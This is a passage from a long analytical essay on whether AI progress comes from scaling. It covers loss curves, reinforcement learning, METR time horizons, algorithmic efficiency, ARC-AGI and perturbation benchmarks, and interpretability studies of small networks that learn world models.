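It's weaker evidence about anything else. Newer models train on more code, so their advantage might be smaller on history or law. Ivanov tested this in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, using 19 models with downloadable weights and web text, code and miscellaneous data that all postdated the models' training. Losses on the three kinds of text were strongly correlated, and his results changed little with the kind he used. This somewhat weakens the objection, though OpenAI's models could be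 different.

Mowshowitz mentions other problems. There is little held-out data, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4. Suppose a model's total loss on a file is 225. If the file is divided into 250 tokens, the loss is 0.90 per token. If a new vocabulary divides it into 240 longer tokens, the loss per token rises to about 0.94, although the model is just as good. Without a correction, this change would hide some of the progress after GPT-4 and make the flat years look flatter. It couldn't explain the drop in 2026 unless OpenAI changed the tokens again.

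The main thing missing from OpenAI's chart is computing power. It plots loss against dates, so it can show that models improved but not how much of the improvement came from scale. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the record as evidence that pretraining still works but wishes for the same chart with training computation on the horizontal axis.

### Ability without a lower loss

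The loss of OpenAI's base models hardly changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later, as Mowshowitz points out, but ability changed a great deal. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, a model trained to reason in writing. Their losses were about the same, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149. The scores match the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. The best models have gained about 16.6 points a year on that index, so o3's 22-point lead equals about 16 months of progress at the frontier. Much of that lead came from reinforcement learning.

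Jared Kaplan, whose team found the 2020 scaling law, is now Anthropic's chief scientist. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool but stresses that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning at all. Techkoll reports that he concluded loss misses much of what makes models capable, because large-scale reinforcement learning greatly increased capabilities while hardly changing the loss.

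Ivanov fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on the Epoch index from its base model's loss and its release date. At the same loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. So about 52 percent of the progress (with an error range of 35 to 75 percent) came from something other than lower loss. This figure is rough, because it rests on only 19 models over 18 months and no controlled experiment. It is also hard to reconcile with the claim that everything after pretraining merely harnesses what pretraining produced, unless harnessing can account for half of all progress.

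In early 2025, OpenAI came close to directly comparing scale with training to reason. GPT-4.5, made mostly by enlarging pretraining, scored 37 percent on the AIME, a school mathematics competition, up from 9 percent for GPT-4o. A much smaller model trained to reason, o3-mini, scored 87 percent. Enlarging the network helped, but training a small one to write out its reasoning helped far more and cost much less.

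Loss can also fall without a matching jump in ability. Techkoll reports that neither Epoch's index nor METR's shows a change in trend in early 2026, when OpenAI's loss began to fall seven times as fast. Three METR researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Progress in that skill may have raised scores while the loss was flat, then contributed less as the loss fell.

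### Time horizons

METR's best-known measure avoids loss altogether. Its researchers have people with the right skills do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and record how long they take. They then fit a curve to a model's results:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z = b × log₂(h / t)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, b is how steeply success falls with length, and h is the model's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a horizon of four hours and a b of 0.7 should complete about 80 percent of one-hour tasks and 20 percent of sixteen-hour tasks. It should reach 99 percent only on tasks of about two and a half minutes or less. A model with a long horizon can therefore still be quite unreliable.

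The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reports that by January 2026 the longest horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025.

The trend is more reliable than any single estimate. In February 2026 METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, but Cotra notes that the 95 percent interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because there were few very long tasks and METR had partly guessed how long people would need for them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, redid the analysis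 with the uncertainty in the human times included. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, though the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, because those tasks would then look shorter than they are.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling in task length adds the same difficulty. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models, but above 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes part of the early growth less impressive and the recent growth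 more impressive.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

The scaling laws predict loss fairly well. A similar law for abilities would let developers forecast what a larger model could do, but in 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google argued that many abilities don't follow one. They called an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small ones. GPT-3 models, for example, scored close to zero on short addition and subtraction problems until they reached about 13 billion weights.

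Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford replied in 2023 that the jumps come from the scoring, as in the earlier example of five-digit numbers. On BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92 percent of the supposedly emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. The team could also make abilities in image networks look emergent by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

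Scoring may not explain every case. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues at Tsinghua University found in 2024 that models did no better than guessing on several tests until their pretraining loss fell below a certain value, even when the scoring gave credit for partial progress. The loss of 0.76 that OpenAI associated with new mathematics might be a similar threshold, though a single series of models isn't enough to establish one.

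All-or-nothing scores are also often the right ones. A proof with one false step is not a proof. If a model makes a fatal mistake in 1 percent of its steps, it has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps. Cutting the error rate to 0.1 percent raises that to nearly 700 steps. An improvement of less than one percentage point per step makes the horizon ten times longer, so a small and gradual gain can produce what users experience as a new ability. (The sum assumes that the model never notices its mistakes. One that can correct them will do better.)

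### Separating scale from better methods

Genewein and colleagues divide the growth of AI into three yearly factors. A dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing power, companies spend 2.5 times as many dollars, and better algorithms reach the same performance with a third of the computing power. Multiplied together, these give the growth of effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms:

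1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25 times a year

Genewein and colleagues round this 11.25-fold growth down to 10. Because the factors multiply, each one's share of the growth is calculated with logarithms. Algorithms account for log 3 / log 11.25, or 45 percent, spending for 38 percent, and hardware for 17 percent. Genewein and colleagues also cite a higher estimate of 6 for algorithms, which would raise their share to 58 percent. Roughly half of the growth in effective compute has therefore come from literal scale, meaning spending and hardware.

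Much of the rest of the growth is credited to "algorithms" but comes from better training text. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of public training recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. They tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better text made training 12 times as efficient over the period, while better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. The combined gain is about 44-fold, or 1.9 times a year, well below the 3 times a year in the DeepMind report.

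The small scale of these experiments may explain the gap. Patel and Han think the main benefit of new designs was to make much larger training runs possible, because big runs used to become unstable or run out of memory. Small models never had these problems, so they don't benefit from the fixes. Conversely, carefully selecting text may matter less for large models, which have the capacity for material of mixed quality.

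Some improvements also save a larger share of computing power as budgets grow. Suppose an old design's loss falls with computing power C as C⁻⁰·⁰⁵, a new one's falls as C⁻⁰·⁰⁶, and the two perform equally well on a small computing budget. If the new design were given a million times that budget, the old one would need 16 times as much computing power as the new one to match it. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT found this pattern in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). An earlier study had estimated that efficiency improved 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, but gains that were the same at every scale could account for less than 100-fold. Most of the remainder came from replacing an older type of network, the LSTM, with the transformer, whose advantage widens as budgets grow.

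The 45 percent figure is less clear-cut than it looks, because algorithms and scale partly cause each other, and no single percentage can capture that. The transformer would have looked like a minor improvement with only the computing power of 2012. Much of the later spending would have bought less without it. Companies also need large computers to discover which ideas work at scale.

Better training methods can still save a lot of money, at least for a company behind the frontier. The start-up Magic reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the computing power, for roughly half a million dollars.

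### Does the 2026 acceleration help the case for scaling?

It gives little support to the narrow reading, on which the same pretraining recipe only has to get bigger. Pretraining clearly still works, though some people had concluded from the flat years that it had stopped. But models improved enormously during those years while the loss hardly fell, so a bigger version of the old recipe can't explain all of the progress. If gw is right, the drop in 2026 came partly from size and partly from two years of accumulated research, and nobody outside OpenAI can say how much came from each without its computing figures.

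The record best fits the middle reading, on which gains should come from pretraining, reinforcement learning and test-time compute, along with ordinary engineering such as better selection of text. If half of the growth comes from better methods, a critic may fairly object that "scaling alone" is the wrong name for it. But an algorithm that cuts costs to a third has the same effect as tripling the budget. Such gains change when a method reaches a given level of ability, not whether it can. Only gains that no affordable amount of the old method would have produced count against the middle reading. Reinforcement learning might have been such a gain, but the middle reading already includes it.

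A more dramatic interpretation is that AI has begun to speed up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this inside the company. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI research done by AI probably caused most of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust.

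nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), a running series of posts on LessWrong, offers a simpler account. OpenAI's progress on the Epoch index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once. AI agents were too weak in 2024 to have caused OpenAI's acceleration, which most people attribute to training models to reason, so perhaps Anthropic just had the same acceleration later. Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, likewise finds that capabilities accelerated around the time when reasoning models arrived and developers made heavier use of reinforcement learning. One of its four measures, on which a model gets only five attempts at writing working code and no outside tools, shows no acceleration at all. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such conditions. This is a warning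 against treating the gains as a rise in ability across the board.

Nostalgebraist's account would support the middle reading, since it requires only more reinforcement learning. METR's would support the middle reading if the AI researchers find only small cost savings, and the wide one if they find a new learning algorithm.

### Text, power and money

Growth at the present rate cannot go on indefinitely, and text may be the first thing to run short. In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that people have written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, and that developers would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. By Hoffmann's formula of 20 tokens per weight, a training run on D tokens takes about 0.3 × D² operations. The full 300 trillion tokens would therefore be enough for a run of 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations, roughly 1,350 times the estimate for GPT-4. If the largest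 runs keep growing fourfold a year, the rate Genewein and colleagues report, they would reach that size about five years after GPT-4, or around 2028.

Today's companies could reach the limit sooner because they train small networks, which are cheaper to run, on far more text than Hoffmann's balance recommends. Patel and Han say the ratio of text to network size can be up to 100 times higher, and at that extreme the same text supports only a hundredth of the computing power. Reusing text could delay the limit. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues showed in 2023 that a model can go over the same text about four times with little loss of benefit. Text written by models may add more. Patel and Han did not test it but regard it as crucial, since nobody is producing another internet's worth of text. Reinforcement learning avoids part of the problem because the model generates its own attempts, although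 people or other models still have to supply tasks and ways to check the answers.

Electricity and chips seem to limit scaling less, at least until 2030. Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that a single site could draw 1 to 5 gigawatts by then, the output of one to five large nuclear reactors. They judged that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, 10,000 times as many as GPT-4's, would probably be feasible. Other forecasters expect the two-gigawatt sites of 2028 to 2030 to provide about 900 times GPT-4's pretraining compute, with slower growth afterwards unless AI companies begin to earn about a trillion dollars a year.

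Money is the clearest limit on scaling. Spending that grows 2.5-fold a year multiplies about 9,500 times in ten years, so a budget of $1 billion would become $9.5 trillion, roughly a third of the yearly output of the United States. Long before that, spending growth has to slow to roughly the growth rate of the economy. If hardware and algorithms kept improving at the same pace, effective compute would then grow about 4.5-fold a year instead of 11-fold. Even this may be optimistic, because some of the algorithmic gains depended on ever larger training runs.

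We can use the scaling laws to estimate how much pretraining could still gain within these limits. By Kaplan's formula, 10,000 times GPT-4's computing power would lower its loss by 37 percent, from OpenAI's figure of 0.91 to about 0.57, if the curve held that far. That is well below the window in which Pachocki expects transformative abilities.

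## Tests on problems made to be unfamiliar

A model may do well on a test because it understands the subject, or because its training included thousands of similar questions. Researchers try to tell which by changing the details of familiar problems or inventing new kinds, so that the model can't have seen them before. It should then fail if it only recalls patterns and succeed if it has grasped the rules. But models have also failed because of mistakes in the tests, and some may have passed because developers trained them on huge numbers of very similar problems.

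### Familiar problems with changed details

The best-known test of altered problems is *GSM-Symbolic*, which Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published in October 2024. They turned 100 school word problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers but the same steps. Most models did a little worse on the new versions, though GPT-4o stayed at about 95 percent. Small drops mean little, because a model that is right 95 percent of the time will vary by about √(100 × 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 2.2 points from one set of 100 questions to the next.

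Adding an irrelevant detail lowered scores far more, by up to 65 percent. Even o1-preview, an early model trained to reason in writing, lost about 17 points. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Mirzadeh's team concluded that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data.

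School problems rarely contain numbers that don't matter, so anyone who has practised on them will tend to use every number. Around 1980, French researchers told 97 pupils that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats, then asked how old the captain was, and 76 of them worked out an age. Their mistake shows that they relied on habit instead of reading the question carefully, but it doesn't show that children can't reason.

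A harder test changes a problem so that the usual method no longer works. For example, x² − 5x + 6 = 0 factorises into (x − 2)(x − 3) = 0, but if the 6 becomes a 5, there are no whole-number solutions and the solver has to switch to the general formula. Kaixuan Huang and colleagues rewrote 279 difficult competition problems in this way for MATH-Perturb (2025). OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 16 points lower on the rewritten problems, and models often applied the original method without checking that it still worked.

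These results are now out of date. GPT-6 Astra has since solved most of the unpublished physics problems that Kagan-Kans described, which had no familiar original for the model to recall.

### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025 another Apple team, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues, published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They chose four puzzles that they could make steadily harder without changing the rules:

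- Tower of Hanoi: move a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. There is one spare peg.
- Checker Jumping: make red and blue checkers change places by sliding and jumping.
- River Crossing: ferry actors and their agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- Blocks World: rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

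The team compared models trained to reason in writing with ordinary versions of the same models. On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary versions did as well or better and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty. Beyond a certain puzzle size, every model's accuracy fell to zero. As the reasoning models approached that size, they began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the exact procedure for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped.

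Much of the criticism concerned the number of moves. To move n disks, a solver moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the other n − 1 on top of it. So the number of moves M satisfies

M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1, which gives M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1

Solving the Tower of Hanoi with fifteen disks takes at least 32,767 moves, and the models had to list every one. If each move takes about ten tokens to write, the full list takes roughly 328,000 tokens, but the limit was 64,000. A model that knew the method perfectly would still have scored zero. A single wrong move also made the whole answer wrong, so a model that erred once in a thousand moves would have had about a 6 in 10¹⁵ chance of getting every move right.

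Alex Lawsen made the point about output limits within days in a reply called *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which he wrote with Claude Opus, partly as a joke. The reply contained mathematical errors, but its main objections were sound. Some models had written that they were cutting the list of moves short to save space. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, models wrote one that worked, though a critic can fairly answer that this program appears in many textbooks. He also pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three. The Apple team had set such puzzles and counted the models' answers as failures.

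Part of the original finding held up. The models also failed with ten disks, which need 1,023 moves, or about 10,000 tokens, well within the limit. Claude 3.7 Sonnet handled the 31 moves for five disks almost perfectly but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. The most likely reason is that its training text contained many more worked examples of the Tower of Hanoi. Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran the experiments in July 2025 and found that models still struggled at around eight disks, even when they could give their moves in small batches. But once the researchers removed the impossible river crossings, models solved some with more than 100 pairs.

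So the reasoning models of 2025 were unreliable at carrying out long procedures unaided. In November of that year, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues overcame this with more test-time compute and ordinary engineering. They had a small language model choose one move at a time, with repeated votes on each move, and it solved the puzzle with 20 disks, making all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. A rough calculation shows why voting helps. If the model picks a wrong move 0.2 percent of the time, errors are independent, and a move wins once it leads by three votes, then the wrong move wins with a probability of about (0.002 / 0.998)³, or 8 in a billion. That makes a million correct moves in a row likely.

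### Puzzles with a new rule every time

François Chollet wanted tasks in which there was nothing useful to recall. In 2019 he published a collection now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In a made-up example, the first grid contains several grey shapes, and the second contains the same shapes, but the one that encloses a hole is now red. Solvers need only basic notions such as objects and symmetry. The organisers keep the tasks used for official scores secret. People need about 30 seconds for each task, and in 2024 Solim LeGris and colleagues at New York University found that the average person solved about 64 percent of one public set.

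The test remained difficult for five years. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet's summary that GPT-3 scored 0 percent in 2020 and GPT-4o 5 percent in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 percent. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, a post by ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet co-founded to run the tests, also reports a score of 87.5 percent for a run that used 172 times as much computing power and made roughly half as many errors. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) puts the cost of that run at about $4,500 a task, compared with about $12 a task for GPT-5.2 a year later.

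ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the grids but combines several rules in each task. People take about five minutes to solve one. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winning team in that year's contest, which limits computing power, scored 24 percent at about $0.20 a task. The team generated artificial puzzles to train its network on, and adjusted the network's weights on each test puzzle's examples before answering. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 contest with 91.25 percent. Outside the contest, GPT-6.2 leads on ARC-AGI-2 with 95.8 percent and shares the top score of 98.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1, according to ARC Prize.

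### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and has a handful of possible actions, but is not told the rules or the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation, which describes the design in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), built 135 games, only 25 of them public, and tested each game on ten members of the public. The foundation says humans can solve 100 percent of the games, but this means that at least two of the ten people finished each one, so a typical person would score lower.

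The score rewards players who learn quickly. For each level a model completes, it gets

level score = (h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the model took and h is the number a typical successful person took. (A cap limits the credit for beating people.) A model that takes twice as many actions as a person gets 25 percent. Later levels count for more, so a model that finished only the first of five levels in every game, at human speed, would score 6.7 percent. The best model at launch scored 0.5 percent, which means that it barely got started.

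The table shows how quickly this changed. In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it writes in its replies. In the provider's setup, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when it gets too long.

| Model | Date (2026) | Standard setup | Provider's setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own run) |
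| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

OpenAI complained in July that the official test discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. Chollet replied, in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, that general settings available to every customer are fair, but software built for the benchmark is not. The 38.3 percent score and the one it is compared with may come from different sets of games, because the title of OpenAI's own post, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), mentions only a tripling. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns against the popular comparison of 7.8 with 99.9 percent, which mixes the two setups. Still, scores on the standard setup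 alone rose from 7.8 to 62.7 percent in two months.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reproduces some of the model's notes, which are unusually relevant to the charge that networks do no explicit reasoning. For each game, Astra invented a compact notation to record where objects were, what each control did and the sequence of moves it planned. In a separate run with programming tools, it played a maze game with guards and wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat, predict patrols and check its predictions against what happened on the screen. People can read, check and revise these notes and programs. In the provider's setup, Astra used fewer actions than the typical person on 96 percent of levels.

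It was much more expensive than a person, though. The 99.9 percent run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while the human testers earned about $13 a game before bonuses.

### Which kind of scaling produced the gains?

On ARC-AGI-1, scaling up pretraining achieved very little by itself. Scores rose only five points from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, a span that covers most of the years when developers concentrated on pretraining, and the foundation reports in *ARC-AGI-3* that base models still did poorly in March 2026. Scores jumped when OpenAI trained models to reason and gave them more test-time compute. This counts against the narrow reading of scaling and supports the middle one. Pretraining still matters, since the foundation also finds that models reason well only in fields that their base model has already learned.

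Practice on similar tasks probably also explains part of the rise. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 on grid puzzles, the prompt contained only numbers and never mentioned ARC, yet the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches ARC's colour code. The foundation suspects that developers, deliberately or not, trained models on so many puzzles of this type that the secret ones no longer required much adaptation. A model can generate such puzzles itself, check its solutions and train on the successful attempts, repeating this millions of times.

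Special preparation can greatly improve a model's score in one game without helping it in another. In one ARC-AGI-3 game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 percent alone and 97.1 percent with software that researchers had built around a few public games. In another game, it scored 0 percent with or without the software. The foundation therefore excludes such software from its official results and made the secret games different from the public ones. These precautions make memorisation an unlikely explanation for Astra's success. However, developers could still have trained on large numbers of invented games, and outsiders can't check whether they did.

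Reasoning longer before each move isn't the main explanation either. In the provider's setup, Astra scored 96.7 percent with its reasoning effort set to none. It could still see earlier turns, so this didn't test single instinctive answers, but the result suggests that keeping track of the whole game mattered more than thinking hard about each turn.

Contest entries are more open about their methods. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on a freely available model that scored 87 percent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2 and 76 percent on the one for ARC-AGI-3. It never trained on the test games. In each game it guesses a rule, tries a few actions to test the guess, and keeps files of confirmed and rejected rules. This is quite close to Popper's picture of guessing and criticism, though the games have simple rules. Frieder credits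 many design and training choices, including reinforcement learning, rather than any single one. Size alone is not decisive on these puzzles. Faisal mentions a network with 76 million weights, a twentieth as many as GPT-2, that scored 36 percent on ARC-AGI-2.

### What a scene implies

People still do much better than models on a newer test. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents 522 questions about photographs and short videos whose answers are implied but not directly shown, such as whether a vehicle will fit between two parked cars or why a person chasing a bus stopped running. People got 93.1 percent right, while GPT-6 Astra, the best of 25 models, got 53.6 percent. Its score was only 6.6 percent without the pictures, so the wording of the questions alone doesn't explain its result.

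The result is almost the reverse of the usual criticism. People answer these questions at a glance, with the fast kind of thinking that critics readily grant to networks. Astra wrote nearly 3,000 tokens of reasoning per question and still got almost half of them wrong. Guo's team sorted the models' failures by cause and found that 53 percent came from misjudging something visible, such as size or direction, 41 percent from failing to infer something hidden, and only 5 percent from faulty logic. More test-time compute brought modest gains.

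The human score overstates how well people do, because the team kept only the 522 questions out of 3,466 on which its reviewers agreed unanimously. The 40-point gap is far too large for this selection to explain, but it is shrinking. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30 percent, and GPT-6.1 Sol, released less than three months later, scored 46.6 percent. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 476*, finds the models' success more interesting than their failure. Many people had assumed that this kind of visual reasoning would need a different system with a built-in model of space, but general-purpose language models already answer nearly half the questions correctly.

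### What a pass or a failure can show

A model's failure on a puzzle is good evidence about that model, provided the puzzle has a solution and the setup lets the model give it, but it is poor evidence about neural networks in general because later models may succeed. Models took five years to pass 75 percent on ARC-AGI-1, about 15 months to come close to 90 percent on ARC-AGI-2, and, in their provider's setup, less than six months to master ARC-AGI-3. Test designers also look for tasks that are easy for people and hard for current AI, so a low first score is partly a result of how they chose the tasks.

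A pass is more informative, at least about the strongest form of the critique. A model can't have memorised the rules of a secret game, so if it works them out, writes them down and uses them on later levels, it is doing something that critics said networks could not do. Its account of the game also covers moves it hasn't tried yet, which is part of what an explanation is for. But the games have fixed rules and a definite goal. ARC Prize says Astra's result is not proof of AGI, and it had said before any model succeeded that mastering the test wouldn't be.

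The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. Faisal reports that it will test for the ability to create new ideas, an ability Deutsch thinks language models lack. Such a test will be harder to mark than a grid puzzle, because the examiners can't write down the right answer beforehand if the idea is really new.

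## Whether networks trained on small artificial worlds find the rules behind them

Outsiders can't check what frontier models were trained on before they were tested. Researchers can avoid this problem by training small networks from scratch on artificial worlds. They choose the rule behind each world, generate every example from it, and train a network only to predict what comes next. Then they check whether the network has learned the rule or a substitute that predicts about as well.

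### A board inside a list of moves

In the board game Othello, a player places a disc to trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between two of their own, and the trapped discs change colour. If a row reads black, white, white, empty, Black may play on the empty square. If the first disc were white, that row would no longer allow the move. Legal moves therefore depend on the colours of discs all over the board, which keep changing.

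Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network on lists of legal Othello moves without giving it the board or the rules. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), the network has 25 million weights and makes legal moves more than 99 percent of the time. To look for a representation of the board inside it, Li's team trained a probe, a small second network that predicts the colour of each square from the first network's internal numbers. The best probe was wrong on 1.7 percent of squares, compared with about a quarter when the first network was untrained.

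A probe can find information that a network never uses, so the team also edited the network's internal numbers until they represented a board with one disc changed. The predicted moves changed to fit the edited board, with about 0.1 errors per position, compared with 2.7 without the edit. The method worked even for boards that no legal game can produce, so recall of similar games can't explain the result.

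Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network represents the Othello board more simply than it first seemed. It records each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead of black or white, and simple vector arithmetic can control its moves. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with seven language models and found the board layout in all of them.

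### Adding on a clock

On a clock, 9 + 5 = 2, because the hours start again after 12. Mathematicians call this modular addition. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI trained small networks on sums of this kind. A network soon got all its training sums right but failed on new ones. After much more training on the same sums, it began to get the new ones right too. The researchers called this delayed improvement grokking.

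Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out in 2023 what one such network was doing. Their clock had 113 hours, and they trained a one-layer transformer on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible sums. The network learned to turn each number into an angle and to combine the angles with two formulas from school trigonometry:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

On an ordinary clock, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. The formulas give a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of 0.87, which correspond to 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock.

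The network scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and this direction. On a single clock with 113 hours, neighbouring numbers are only 3.2 degrees apart, so the right answer would score 1 and the next number 0.998. To separate them, the network uses five clocks, whose hands move 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times as far per hour. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the next number about −2.

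The network developed the trigonometric method gradually, alongside the memorised answers, even though its improvement on new sums looked sudden. Training also shrank all the weights slightly at every step. This eventually removed the memorised answers, because they need larger weights than the trigonometric method does.

This is a clear counterexample to the claim that training can only store and blend examples. Nobody supplied the formulas, and the network used them correctly on thousands of sums it had never seen. But it can't add on a clock with 114 hours, as a child who understands clocks could. Training on the same data can also produce different methods. Later in 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that slightly different networks average the positions of the two hands instead.

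### Taxi routes through Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. Each training example gave a start, a destination and a list of turns such as "E, N, N, NW". One network trained on shortest routes and another on 91 million random walks. Both chose a legal next turn almost 100 percent of the time, and the network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97 percent of new trips.

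A program can score highly on making legal moves without keeping track of the state of the game. In one of the paper's examples, players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs, until every column is full. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move more than 99 percent of the time.

Vafa's team therefore used a stricter test, which checked whether a network allowed the same onward routes after two different routes to the same intersection, given the same destination. The random-walk network scored 0.50 out of 1, and the shortest-route network scored 0.10. The team also drew the street map that best fitted the random-walk network's routes, and it had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. Correct routes with random errors added at the network's error rate gave a much better map.

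When the testers forced detours by replacing 10 percent of the turns with the legal turn the network ranked lowest, the shortest-route network completed 6 percent of its trips. The random-walk network still completed all of its trips at that level, but only 51 percent when the testers replaced 75 percent of the turns.

Transformer cites this as evidence that the network's internal picture of the city was full of nonsensical routes. However, Vafa's team drew the map from the network's output. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside the random-walk network and found an accurate map. For 99.6 percent of intersections, they could tell at least nine times out of ten when the taxi was there. They then edited the network's internal record of the taxi's position, moving it to another intersection next to the taxi's goal. The network's next turn was correct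 for the new position in 93 percent of trials, compared with 8 percent after random edits.

According to Beckmann and his co-authors, the network has a good map, and its errors come from failing to track its position on it. The network represents about 4,500 intersections in a few hundred dimensions, so their codes overlap. Late in a long trip, the signal for the true position weakens, and the signal for a wrong intersection can become stronger. When the researchers strengthened the true signal, the share of trips without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 percent.

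This defence doesn't extend to the shortest-route network, from which researchers could reliably read only 12.7 percent of intersections. Its training data had no examples of what happens after a wrong turn, so it didn't need most of the map.

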